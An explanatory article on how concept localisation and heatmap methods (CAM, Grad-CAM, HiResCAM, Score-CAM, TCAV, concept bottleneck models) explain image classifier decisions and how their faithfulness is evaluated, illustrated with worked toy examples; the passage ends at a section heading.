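# Evaluating concept localisation methods for explaining neural network decisions

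## What a heatmap shows and what a concept score shows

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "zebra" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose internal numbers come from training on labelled examples rather than from rules a person wrote, so nobody can find the reasons for a decision by reading the code. There are two main ways to explain a single decision. A heatmap is a coloured overlay that marks the regions of the image that raised the score of the chosen class. A concept-based explanation is a list of properties, such as "striped" or "has a beak", with a number for each. Concept localisation methods combine the two by attaching a region of the image to each concept, and many also estimate how much each concept contributed to the decision. Evaluating these methods means finding out whether the regions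 and numbers are right, which is difficult because most networks have no independent record of the right answer.

### From image to class score

The usual starting point is a convolutional neural network. Each layer slides small filters across the image, or across the previous layer's output, and records how strongly each filter responds at every position. Each filter's responses form one channel of the layer, and the grid of values in that channel is called its activation map. Late layers have many channels on a coarse grid. The adapted networks in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) had 1,024 channels in their last convolutional layer, on a grid of 13×13 or 14×14 cells, so each cell stands for a patch of the photograph rather than a single pixel.

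The network has to turn these grids into one score per class. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, proposed global average pooling, which replaces each activation map with its mean, and they used one map per class. Zhou and colleagues instead placed a linear layer after the pooling, with one weight per channel for each class. The raw class score, called the logit, is the weighted sum of the channel means. The softmax function then turns the logits of all the classes into probabilities.

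Averaging and weighting are both linear operations, so their order does not matter. If *A*ₖ is the activation map of channel *k* and *w*ₖ is the weight that a class gives to that channel, then

logit = Σₖ *w*ₖ · mean(*A*ₖ) = mean(Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ).

The grid inside the last bracket is the class activation map, the main example of a class map, which is a heatmap of the regions that raise one class's score. Zhou and colleagues summed over the cells instead of averaging as this formula does, which changes only the scale. They also set the bias (the constant term a linear layer normally adds) to zero, as does the example below.

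### A zebra on a 2×2 grid

Suppose a network ends in a 2×2 grid with two channels, one that responds to stripes and one that responds to grass, and its input is a photograph of a zebra on a lawn. Writing a slash between rows, the stripes channel is (4, 0 / 0, 0) and the grass channel is (0, 0 / 2, 2). Each channel has a mean of 1. For the zebra class, the weights are 3 for stripes and 1 for grass, so the logit is 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. The class map is (12, 0 / 2, 2), and its mean is also 4.

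The mean of the stripes channel, 1, is a concept score, which measures how strongly the network detects stripes in this image. The grid (4, 0 / 0, 0) is a concept map, a heatmap of the regions that produce that score. Neither depends on the zebra class. The weight times the mean, 3, is the concept contribution, the amount by which stripes raise the zebra logit. Grass has the same concept score as stripes but a third of the contribution.

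### Where, what and how much

An explanation of a decision can show where the evidence was, what it was, or how much it counted. Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heatmaps*, sort existing methods by which of these they show. According to the paper, heatmap methods show only where the evidence was, and concept methods applied to a trained network show what it was. Concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which first predict concepts and then predict the class from them, show what the evidence was and how much it counted, but give little help with where it was. The sorting is rough, since some older methods already localise concepts and score their contributions, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge.

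The toy network shows why one answer does not supply the others. Every row below has the same zebra logit, 4.

| Network and image | Class map | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Original: weights 3 for stripes, 1 for grass | 12, 0 / 2, 2 | stripes 3, grass 1 |
| Weights 0 for stripes, 4 for grass | 0, 0 / 8, 8 | stripes 0, grass 4 |
| Original weights, stripes in the top right cell | 0, 12 / 2, 2 | stripes 3, grass 1 |
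| Original weights, plus a black-and-white channel with weight 0 that fires in the same cell as stripes | 12, 0 / 2, 2 | stripes 3, black-and-white 0, grass 1 |
| The same, with the stripes and black-and-white weights swapped | 12, 0 / 2, 2 | stripes 0, black-and-white 3, grass 1 |

With weights of 0 and 4, the stripes channel still has a concept score of 1 and its concept map still picks out the top left cell, but stripes contribute nothing to the decision, which depends entirely on the lawn. A concept map or a high concept score is therefore evidence only that the network detects something, not that the class score depends on it. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found that, in trained networks, the images that activate a channel most strongly are not always those in which the channel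 matters most to the prediction.

Moving the stripes to another cell, by contrast, changes the class map but not the contributions, because averaging discards position. Lin and colleagues counted this as an advantage, since it makes a classifier less sensitive to where an object is, but it makes an explanation less informative. If the stripes belonged to a deckchair behind the animal, their contribution would still be 3. This is a practical problem for CBMs because users see named concepts and may assume that each name refers to the matching part of the picture. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found in *CBM-Bench* that CBMs can predict concepts accurately while the evidence for those concepts lies largely outside the regions where people marked them. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) report in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that, for bottlenecks fitted to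 a network after training, the concepts with the highest importance were in many cases not in the image at all.

In the last two rows, stripes and black-and-white colouring occupy the same cell, so any division of the weight of 3 between them yields the same 12. The two networks therefore produce identical heatmaps for this photograph, but for different reasons. Their outputs differ for a photograph of a black-and-white cow on the same lawn, where the black-and-white channel keeps its old values and the stripes channel is zero. The first network gives "zebra" a logit of 1, while the second gives it 4, as high as for the zebra. The class map for the zebra added up to the logit in both networks, but it did not show how each network divided the weight between stripes and colouring.

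Such overlaps are common in real images. Achtibat and colleagues examined a classifier's prediction of "Northern Flicker", a woodpecker, and found that the heatmap centred on the bird's head, especially its black eye and red stripe. The heatmap did not show whether colour or shape had been decisive, and heatmaps for other birds also nearly always highlighted the head or upper body. In a network that estimates age from faces, the heatmaps for three people all marked the eyes. When the researchers separated the channels, they found that large irises supported the youngest age group, visible white of the eye and eyebrows supported the middle one, and wrinkles around the eyes supported the oldest. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a golf ball, whose dimples and round outline share a location. The method therefore reports a concept's map and its contribution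 separately, and two concepts with similar maps can receive very different contributions.

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) keeps the three answers together by splitting the class map into one heatmap per concept. In the original zebra network, these are (12, 0 / 0, 0) for stripes and (0, 0 / 2, 2) for grass. They add up to the class map, and their means, 3 and 1, are the contributions. After the swap, the first heatmap belongs to "black-and-white" instead, so the ambiguity disappears. The split is exact only if every operation between the concepts and the logit is linear.

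Earlier layers do not normally meet that condition. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) build a network in which the concept contributions from any layer sum exactly to the logit. In one of their examples, the concept "yellow" contributes 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". For ordinary networks, researchers have to estimate contributions, and the estimates may not sum to the logit. De Santis and colleagues warn against summing theirs because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap.

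### How real networks differ from the example

The zebra network has one named channel per concept, but researchers do not agree on what a concept is. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) review several definitions in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*. One requires that a concept be important for the model's decision. Another, which they describe as the most common, requires only that people can express it in natural language. A third treats a concept as a meaningful region of an image. In the second row of the table, "stripes" is a concept under the language-based definition but not under the one that requires importance. In practice, researchers use the word for colours, textures, materials, objects and their parts, and properties of a whole scene such as "sunny". They also use it for any structure inside the network that they take to represent one of these.

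That structure is rarely a single channel. A layer with 1,024 channels holds 1,024 numbers at each cell, and these define a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. Equating a concept with a channel means equating it with one axis of that space, which Vielhaben and colleagues class as the most constrained definition. A looser definition allows any direction, meaning any weighted mixture of channels. A direction that represents a concept is called a concept activation vector (CAV). Vielhaben and colleagues go further and allow a concept to fill a subspace with several dimensions.

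*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) provides evidence against the one-channel view. It examined the channels that two earlier methods had paired with concepts in ResNet50, a widely used classifier. The channel with the highest matching score was not always the most suitable, and the best channel varied from image to image. A heatmap of one channel labelled "stripes" may therefore show only part of what the network detects as stripes, or show other things as well.

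The example also treats a grid cell as a region of the photograph. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this a "huge leap of trust", but explains that it roughly works because convolution preserves position, so each cell responds to a limited patch around the corresponding place in the image. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network that could not use the lower part of its input, and most of the class map methods they examined still gave that part positive values. Some of those methods, such as Grad-CAM, extend the class activation map to networks without the final layers it requires. Heatmaps are only supposed to show location, and even that needs checking.

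### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers check explanations against two different standards. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, and plausibility is how closely it matches what a person expects. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated the two for language models, and researchers who work on images also use these terms.

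People asked to outline the evidence for "zebra" will outline the zebra. For the network with weights of 0 and 4, which ignores stripes, a method that returned the stripes map would agree with them perfectly but be wrong about the network. The true class map, (0, 0 / 8, 8), has no positive values on the animal, so it would do as badly as possible against the outline, even though it would reveal that the network classifies lawns as zebras.

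A good match is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. An accurate classifier will often rely on the object that people expect, so a method that traced conspicuous objects would look right much of the time without using the network at all. The systematic review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) repeats the warning that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" tests the accuracy of the classifier and not the faithfulness of the explanation. Concept heatmaps carry the same risk. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) traced a bird classifier's concept predictions back to the image and found that the network generally used the entire bird. A user who saw only one of these maps could conclude that the network had used the correct features, although the same pixels also drove its predictions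 of other concepts. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and trusts the reasons given for it.

A poor match is hard to interpret because the fault may lie with the classifier, as with the lawn, or with the explanation method. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) discusses this point, which comes from Gilpin and colleagues. The expectation can also be too narrow. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found concepts in their networks, such as a ship's mast and the blaze on a dog's face, that the standard human annotations of object parts omit or divide up differently. A correct explanation could therefore score low against those annotations.

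Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, accordingly places localisation metrics, which score how well a heatmap matches a marked region, under plausibility. That seems right for ordinary photographs, but less clearly so when researchers have designed the task so that they know which region the network must use, because the marked region then shows what the network relies on.

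Anyone can work out the faithful answer in the zebra example by hand, but nobody observes a deep network's reasons directly, so researchers use indirect tests. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out for language models. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that researchers should not claim faithfulness until someone has solved the problem of having no known right answer. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between models, tasks and kinds of input. Their position is easier to work with because ten concepts cannot reproduce everything that a layer of 1,024 channels computes. Some loss is certain, and a test can try to measure it.

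## How class activation maps and concept maps are computed

### The original class activation map

The zebra network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the design for which Zhou and colleagues devised the class activation map. The map's value in each grid cell is the weighted sum of the activations there. Its mean is exactly the logit because each channel has the same weight for the class at every position.

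Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, adds the class's bias to every cell of the map. Each value is then the logit the network would give if the whole grid looked like that cell, and the mean of these cell logits is the logit of the image. Repeating the calculation for every class shows which class has the highest logit in each cell. In one photograph of a garden spider, that class is "spider web" for cells on the web, although the network classifies the image as "garden spider".

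The last step is upsampling, which enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the photograph. The method can produce a map for any class, not only the predicted one. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

The main drawback is that few networks at the time had the required final layers. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the last layers of three well-known classifiers, add new ones and retrain the networks on the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by only 1–2% in most cases, but the resulting maps explain the altered networks, not the originals.

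### Grad-CAM

Many networks have several fully connected layers after the last convolution. In such a layer every output depends on every input, so no single weight links a channel to a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the missing weight with a gradient, which requires no change to the network. For an image and a class with logit *y*, the steps are:

1. Compute the gradient ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*u*) for every channel *k* and cell *u*, where *A*ₖ(*u*) is the activation of that channel in that cell. The gradient is the rate at which the logit would rise if that one activation rose slightly.
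2. Average the gradient of each channel over the *N* cells to get one weight per channel: *α*ₖ = (1/*N*) Σᵤ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*u*).
3. Add up the activation maps with these weights: Σₖ *α*ₖ · *A*ₖ(*u*).
4. Set negative values to zero, an operation called rectification or ReLU.
5. Upsample the result to the size of the image, usually after scaling it to run from 0 to 1.

Selvaraju and colleagues rectify the map to keep only the regions that support the class, because they expect negative regions to belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes marked more than the target class. However, rectification makes a region that lowered the score look the same as one that had no effect. Scaling also hides the size of the score, so a confident decision and a marginal one can produce equally bright maps.

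In the zebra network, Grad-CAM gives the same picture as the original method. Each cell of the stripes channel contributes a quarter of the mean, which the network multiplies by 3, so the gradient is 3/4 in every cell. For grass it is 1/4. The Grad-CAM map is therefore (3, 0 / 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of the class map (12, 0 / 2, 2), and the two are identical after scaling. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, prove that the two methods match in this way at the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer. Several common families, including ResNets and DenseNets, end this way.

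### Why averaging the gradient can fail

Averaging is harmless in those networks because a channel's gradient is the same in every cell, but not in networks that skip the pooling and give each cell its own weight. Suppose such a network has one channel and two cells, with activations of 1 on the left and 3 on the right. If the class weights are 5 for the left cell and −1 for the right, the score is 5 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 2.

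| | Left cell | Right cell | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 3 | |
| Weight, which is also the gradient | 5 | −1 | |
| Grad-CAM: average gradient (2) × activation | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| HiResCAM: gradient × activation in each cell | 5 | −3 | 2 |

Grad-CAM gives the right cell three times the value of the left one, although the right cell lowers the score. Setting the right cell's activation to zero would raise the score from 2 to 5, and setting the left cell's to zero would lower it from 2 to −3.

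HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, omits the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

*H*(*u*) = Σₖ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*u*) · *A*ₖ(*u*).

When the last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer, the gradients are that layer's weights, and the products of gradients and activations are the terms the network adds to compute the score. The map therefore sums to the score, apart from any bias. This is true only before rectification, which replaces negative values with zero. For example, rectification turns (5, −3) into (5, 0), which changes the sum from 2 to 5.

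The difference also appears in trained networks. Draelos and Carin built two classifiers with one fully connected layer and no pooling, and Grad-CAM's maps differed from the actual terms for all 20 object classes in their test images. Crowd workers nevertheless judged Grad-CAM's maps to be more focused on the object for most classes, so the less faithful method often seemed more plausible. In chest scans, Grad-CAM placed the evidence for two lung abnormalities on the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM placed it in the lungs. HiResCAM is more trustworthy because of the proof, in the networks to which it applies, and not because a doctor would expect the evidence to be in the lungs.

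Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, show that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are the two extremes of one family of methods. Grad-CAM replaces each channel's gradient with its mean, so that (5, −1) becomes (2, 2), while HiResCAM uses the full gradient. Methods between these extremes keep only the strongest spatial patterns in the gradient. They prove that Grad-CAM's uniform pattern never approximates the gradient better than the strongest single pattern does, and that the two are equally good only when the strongest pattern is itself uniform. Because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, this does not establish how well any of these maps predicts the effect of removing a whole region.

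HiResCAM's guarantee also does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers. Suppose the later layers compute the score as 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the activations of two cells, so that the score stops rising once *a* + *b* reaches 1. If both activations are 1, the score is 1, and a small change in either has no effect. Both gradients are then zero, a problem called saturation, so both methods return a blank map even though removing the two cells together would reduce the score to 0.

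### Score-CAM

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) use no gradients in *Score-CAM*, partly because of saturation. They also found a case in which Grad-CAM's weights ranked channels wrongly. For each of three channels, they gave the network only the part of the image where that channel was active. The channel with the largest weight raised the class score least.

Score-CAM uses this check to weight the channels. It enlarges a channel's activation map to the size of the image, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it, which darkens everything outside the channel's active region. It then runs the network on the masked image and subtracts the class score of a baseline image from the result. After doing this for every channel, it applies a softmax to the differences to get weights that add up to 1. The final map is the weighted sum of the activation maps, with negative values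 set to zero. Without the softmax, the map for "cat" in a photograph of a cat and a dog covered both animals.

Score-CAM is slow because it runs the network once per channel. In experiments by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, it was about eight times slower than the gradient methods. The masked images also differ from the photographs the network was trained on, so a change in score may partly reflect the masking itself.

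Score-CAM's softmax weights are always positive, so a channel whose region lowers the class score still adds to the map. Score-CAM also gives each channel a single weight for all its cells, as Grad-CAM does. The two-cell network has only one channel, whose softmax weight must be 1, so Score-CAM returns (1, 3) and again gives the higher value to the cell that lowers the score.

### Highlighting what the network cannot use

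Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied the most extreme form of this failure, in which a map marks a region that cannot affect the score. They first proved a theorem about a small network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each block of cells, and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid to zero and drew all the other weights at random. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not blank, including in the lower half, which the network does not use.

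Much of this result comes from rectification. Random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so without rectification the values in the ignored half would average zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that training could also change the result, so their experiment with a trained network is more informative.

For that experiment they adapted VGG16, a classifier with three fully connected layers, and permanently cut the connections from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in its last grid. As a result, the bottom 24% of the image could not influence any class score. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for a version with all its connections. The test images contained two animals of the same class, one of them in this bottom area. A hundred were composites of two photographs, and an image generator produced another hundred.

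The researchers compared each map's size inside the unusable area with its overall size, where size is the square root of the sum of squared values. On a scale from 0 to 100, Grad-CAM scored about 22 on both sets of images and Score-CAM scored 19 to 20. A map with the same value everywhere would score about 49, so both methods favoured the usable area, but the correct score is 0. Only HiResCAM scored 0, which was almost inevitable because the gradient is zero in any cell that the next layer ignores.

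### Vision transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which have no convolutional activation maps to weight. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, an operation called self-attention updates each token with information from the others. The standard design adds a class token, which corresponds to no patch, and computes the logits from that token alone.

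To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, researchers usually set the class token aside, arrange the other tokens in the order of their patches, and treat each dimension of the token vectors as a channel. They can then compute gradients and weighted sums much as they would for a convolutional network, but they have to make several extra choices. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six places within each layer that the values could come from. The weights can come from the gradients of either the patch tokens or the class token, and the map can come from any layer.

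For one standard model, these choices yield well over 100 different maps of the same image and class. When Wall and colleagues drew them for a photograph of a terrier, some marked the dog, some marked its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the expected map. The final layer, the usual choice in convolutional networks, could give a nearly blank map because only the class token goes on from there to the logits. The patch tokens no longer affect the logits, so their gradients vanish.

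Few papers explain which map they show. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. They found that 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 13 cited no source for the method. Only 26 justified adapting the method to transformers or cited earlier work that explicitly did so. A researcher who reports only "Grad-CAM" could have picked the most convincing of many maps, even unintentionally, and readers could not reproduce the map. The audit does not establish which map is most faithful.

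Some transformers average the patch tokens and apply one linear layer, which makes them simpler to explain. As Karjauv points out, the original class activation map formula then works unchanged, and the cell logits average exactly to the image's logit.

### What a grid cell stands for

Dividing the logit exactly among cells does not divide it exactly among regions of the photograph, because a cell in a late layer can contain information from far outside its own patch. Each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring cells, so the area that can influence a cell grows from layer to layer. The altered VGG16 ignored the bottom 9 rows of the grid, and HiResCAM correctly left those cells blank. This blanked out the bottom 61% of the picture, although only the bottom 24% had no influence on the score. The pixels in between could still affect the score through cells higher up.

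Self-attention can carry information across the whole image in a single layer. Karjauv measured the effect in five ImageNet classifiers by computing which class each cell favoured and comparing the cells with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. In two transformer-based classifiers, Swin and MaxViT, at least one cell outside the box favoured the object's class in 89% and 90% of images. When Karjauv covered the object, these figures fell to 36% and 38%. In three convolutional networks, they fell from 35–55% to 25–35%. Much of the evidence in the transformers' background cells had evidently come from the object.

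An image counted if it had at least one such cell, so the percentages do not measure how much of the background was affected. Covering an object can also introduce errors. When Karjauv covered the garden spider, some web cells switched from "spider web" to "garden spider". The same happened when the cover was placed over a photograph edited to remove the spider, which suggests that the cover caused the switch.

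A high value on the lawn behind a zebra may therefore mean that the network relies on grass, or that the cells on the lawn contain information about the zebra. The risk of this ambiguity is greater in transformers, but the masked VGG16 shows that it also exists in convolutional networks.

A map also cannot show detail finer than one cell, because each cell has only one value. Upsampling only makes the map look smoother. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest combining several layers when the object is small, and estimate that the finer grids of earlier layers begin to help when the object covers fewer than about four cells. However, HiResCAM's guarantee covers only the last convolutional layer, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM distinguished classes less well in earlier layers.

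### From class maps to concept maps

Selvaraju and colleagues note that Grad-CAM can explain any output that has a gradient, such as a word in an image caption. The same idea leads from class maps to concept maps: the calculation starts from a concept score instead of a class score. In the simplest case, only the weights change:

*C*(*u*) = Σₖ *v*ₖ · *A*ₖ(*u*),

where *v*ₖ is the weight of channel *k* for the concept. If the concept score is the sum of the channel means with these weights, it equals the mean of *C*, by the same arithmetic that links the class activation map to the logit. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the weights.

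The most restrictive choice gives one channel a weight of 1 and all the others 0, so the concept map is that channel's activation map. To find suitable channels, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scores each channel against a large set of images with labelled concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) automatically describes individual channels using CLIP, a model that compares images with text.

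There is some evidence for looking for concepts in single channels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that channels were significantly more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of axes in the activation space. But this is better evidence for naming channels than for assuming that every concept has its own channel. Kuroki and Yamasaki's finding that the best channel for a concept varied from image to image counts against that assumption.

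*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) spreads each concept over many channels by training a weight for each channel. According to *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces* (2023), Fong and Vedaldi also tested a version with only a few non-zero weights and recommended 16 channels for explaining object concepts. The 2023 paper describes the single-channel approach as naive.

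A concept activation vector (CAV) can also supply the weights. In Visual-TCAV, De Santis and colleagues collect example images of a concept and a set of random images, average the network's activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. They then average the difference over all positions, which leaves one number per channel. This deliberately discards position, since stripes should count as stripes wherever they appear in the examples, whereas Grad-CAM's spatial average can lose information that the class score depends on.

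The quality of these weights depends on the example images. If most photographs of stripes show zebras on grass, the difference between the averages will include grass, and the map for "stripes" may highlight a lawn. *ConEx* (2026) tries to prevent this by computing its CAVs from automatically segmented regions that contain the concept, instead of whole photographs. It weights and adds the channels in much the same way as Visual-TCAV and removes negative values. It then divides the map by the largest value that the average concept example produces, so that brightness can be compared across images and concepts.

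### Concept Localization Maps

Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, instead trace the concept score back to the pixels. They first train a linear classifier to recognise a concept from one layer's activations. The classifier's weights form the CAV, and its output is the concept score. They then apply one of two standard heatmap techniques.

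The gradient version keeps the 10% of activations with the largest weights, positive or negative, and measures how strongly each pixel affects them. It repeats this on 15 noisy copies of the image and combines the gradients by averaging their squares or taking their variance. Both discard the sign, so the map does not separate evidence for the concept from evidence against it.

The occlusion version slides a 30-pixel-wide black square over the image in 10-pixel steps and records how the concept score changes. This tests the concept score directly, and it located concepts better than the gradient version, which often also marked neighbouring objects. But it is slow, and its resolution depends on the square and step sizes.

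Lucieri and colleagues also applied the method to a network trained to classify faces as male or female. The map for "sideburns" marked beards in general and never sideburns, and the concept classifier often mistook hats for baldness. The researchers suggest that the network had learned a general representation of facial hair, since distinguishing between styles would not help with its task. In such a case, the map may correctly show where the CAV responds, even though the researchers gave the CAV the wrong name.

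### Whether the class decision used the concept

The weights *v*ₖ come from the concept, and the calculation uses neither the class weights nor the gradient of the class score. The zebra network's stripes map was therefore the same whether stripes had a weight of 3 or 0. Similarly, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report that heatmaps showing only the main patterns in a layer's activations barely changed when they randomised the classifier's last layer.

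Lucieri and colleagues created artificial images of small geometric shapes for their tests. An image's class depends on combinations of eight of these shapes, such as a hexagon with a star. Crosses and lines also appear, but at random, regardless of class. A researcher can train a concept classifier for crosses just as for stars, and the resulting map could locate every cross correctly even if the network's decision never depended on one.

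Overlap between a concept map and a class map does not show that the class score depends on the concept, because the score may depend on something else in the same cells, such as a zebra's black-and-white colouring. To test that dependence, a method has to estimate how much the concept changes the class score, as Visual-TCAV, CE-FAM and FaCT do alongside their maps.

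## How concept contributions are computed

Researchers link a concept to the class score in two main ways. Some methods estimate sensitivity, which is how fast the class score would rise if the network detected slightly more of the concept. Others divide the score into additive shares, one per concept. In the zebra network, the logit is 3 times the stripes score plus the grass score. Its sensitivity to stripes is therefore 3 for any image, even one of an empty beach, whereas the stripes' share of the logit is 3 for the zebra and 0 for the beach. The methods also differ in whether they describe one image or a whole class.

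### TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user chooses. The steps are:

1. Collect example images of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. Some of the paper's experiments used only 30 examples from a search engine.
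2. Record one layer's activations for both sets and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. The CAV, *v*, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1.
3. For each image *x* of the class, compute the directional derivative *S*(*x*) = ∇*y* · *v*, where ∇*y* is the gradient of the class logit *y* with respect to the layer's activations. This is the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move towards the concept.
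4. Compute the TCAV score, the share of the class's images for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

TCAV measures sensitivity for a whole class and keeps only the sign of each derivative. In the zebra network, the derivative is 3 for stripes and 1 for grass in every image, so both concepts get a TCAV score of 1. A high score means that the concept consistently raises the logit, but the increase may be tiny. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the derivatives instead.

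A CAV can be computed from any set of images, even if they have nothing in common. Because the zebra network has the same gradient for every image, a random direction gives a TCAV score of either 0 or 1, each about half the time. A single high score could therefore be due to chance. To address this, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV against many batches of random images, typically 500, and keep only the concepts whose average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5 in a two-sided t-test.

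In two widely used networks, TCAV linked red to fire engines, stripes to zebras, and Siberian huskies to dogsleds. Red and stripes are not among the classes the networks learned to recognise, so researchers can use TCAV to test for properties that nobody labelled during training.

### How the example images affect the answer

The images that define a concept, often called the probe dataset, can distort the concept's sensitivity as well as its map. If all the examples of stripes show zebras on grass, and stripes and grass distinguish them from the random images equally well, the CAV points halfway between the two channels, in the direction (1, 1)/√2. For the network that gives stripes a weight of 0 and grass a weight of 4, the directional derivative is 4/√2, or about 2.8, in every image. "Stripes" therefore gets a TCAV score of 1, even though stripes do not affect the network's output. The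 t-test does not detect the error, because each run replaces the random images but keeps the same examples of the concept.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* that the choice of probe dataset strongly affects concept-based explanations of the same network. One partial check on a CAV is to sort other images by their similarity to it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which suggests the CAV had picked up business clothing. This check can expose an unwanted association, but only if the user thinks of suitable images to sort.

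Even well-chosen examples can produce overlapping concepts. The CAVs for brown hair and black hair, for instance, are far from perpendicular, because both include the network's representation of hair. Adding their effects therefore counts the shared part twice. In the original zebra network, one could estimate a concept's contribution by multiplying the activation along its CAV by the directional derivative. This gives 3 for stripes and 4 for the mixed direction (1, 1)/√2. These add up to 7, but the logit is only 4.

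Kim and colleagues propose relative CAVs for such cases. The user compares stripes with related concepts, such as dotted and meshed textures, instead of random images. If all the examples contain similar amounts of grass, grass no longer helps the classifier separate them and should have little effect on the CAV. The user then learns whether stripes matter more than dots or meshes, rather than whether texture matters at all.

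### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

A CBM avoids the search for a direction by making concept scores part of the classifier. In the versions by Koh and colleagues (2020), as Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, describe them, people label each training image with the concepts it contains. One part of the model learns to predict those labels, and the next part, the head, predicts the class from the predicted concepts alone. If the head is linear, the logit is

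*y* = *b* + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · *c*ᵢ(*x*),

where *c*ᵢ(*x*) is the score of concept *i* for image *x*, *w*ᵢ is its weight for the class and *b* is the bias. The contribution of concept *i* is *w*ᵢ · *c*ᵢ(*x*). It is an additive share for one image, and together with the bias the shares equal the logit exactly. The weight alone is the sensitivity, which is the same for every image.

The shares depend on how the model represents concept scores. Some versions pass probabilities between 0 and 1 to the head, and others pass the raw scores from which they compute those probabilities. A concept that is almost certainly absent, with a probability of 0.02, has a raw score of about −3.9. If its weight is 1, it adds only 0.02 to the logit when the head receives probabilities, but lowers the logit by 3.9 when the head receives raw scores. If its weight is −1, the raw score raises the logit by 3.9. An absent concept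 can therefore be a legitimate reason for a decision, but a user may miss this if the explanation lists only the concept's name and a large number.

A more serious problem is leakage, in which a concept score contains information about the class that is unrelated to the named concept. Suppose a CBM has a single concept, "striped", and has to tell tigers from zebras. Both are striped, so a score that only indicates whether an animal is striped cannot separate them. But if the model is trained to predict the concept and the class together, it can learn to give zebras a score of 0.91 and tigers a score of 0.97. A head with a weight of 100 and a bias of −94 turns these into tiger logits of −3 and 3. The concept predictions look accurate and the shares still add up, but the contribution of "striped" now includes information that distinguishes tigers from zebras.

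Training the concept predictor first and then freezing it removes the incentive to encode such a signal, but the predictor may still happen to be more confident about tigers. Concept embedding models leave more room for extra signals because they give the head a vector for each concept instead of one number. Kůr and colleagues note that these vectors can retain predictive information beyond the concept score. This information may improve the classifier, but it also means that the contribution of a vector labelled "striped" may reflect something other than stripes.

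### Discovered concepts: ACE, ICE and CRAFT

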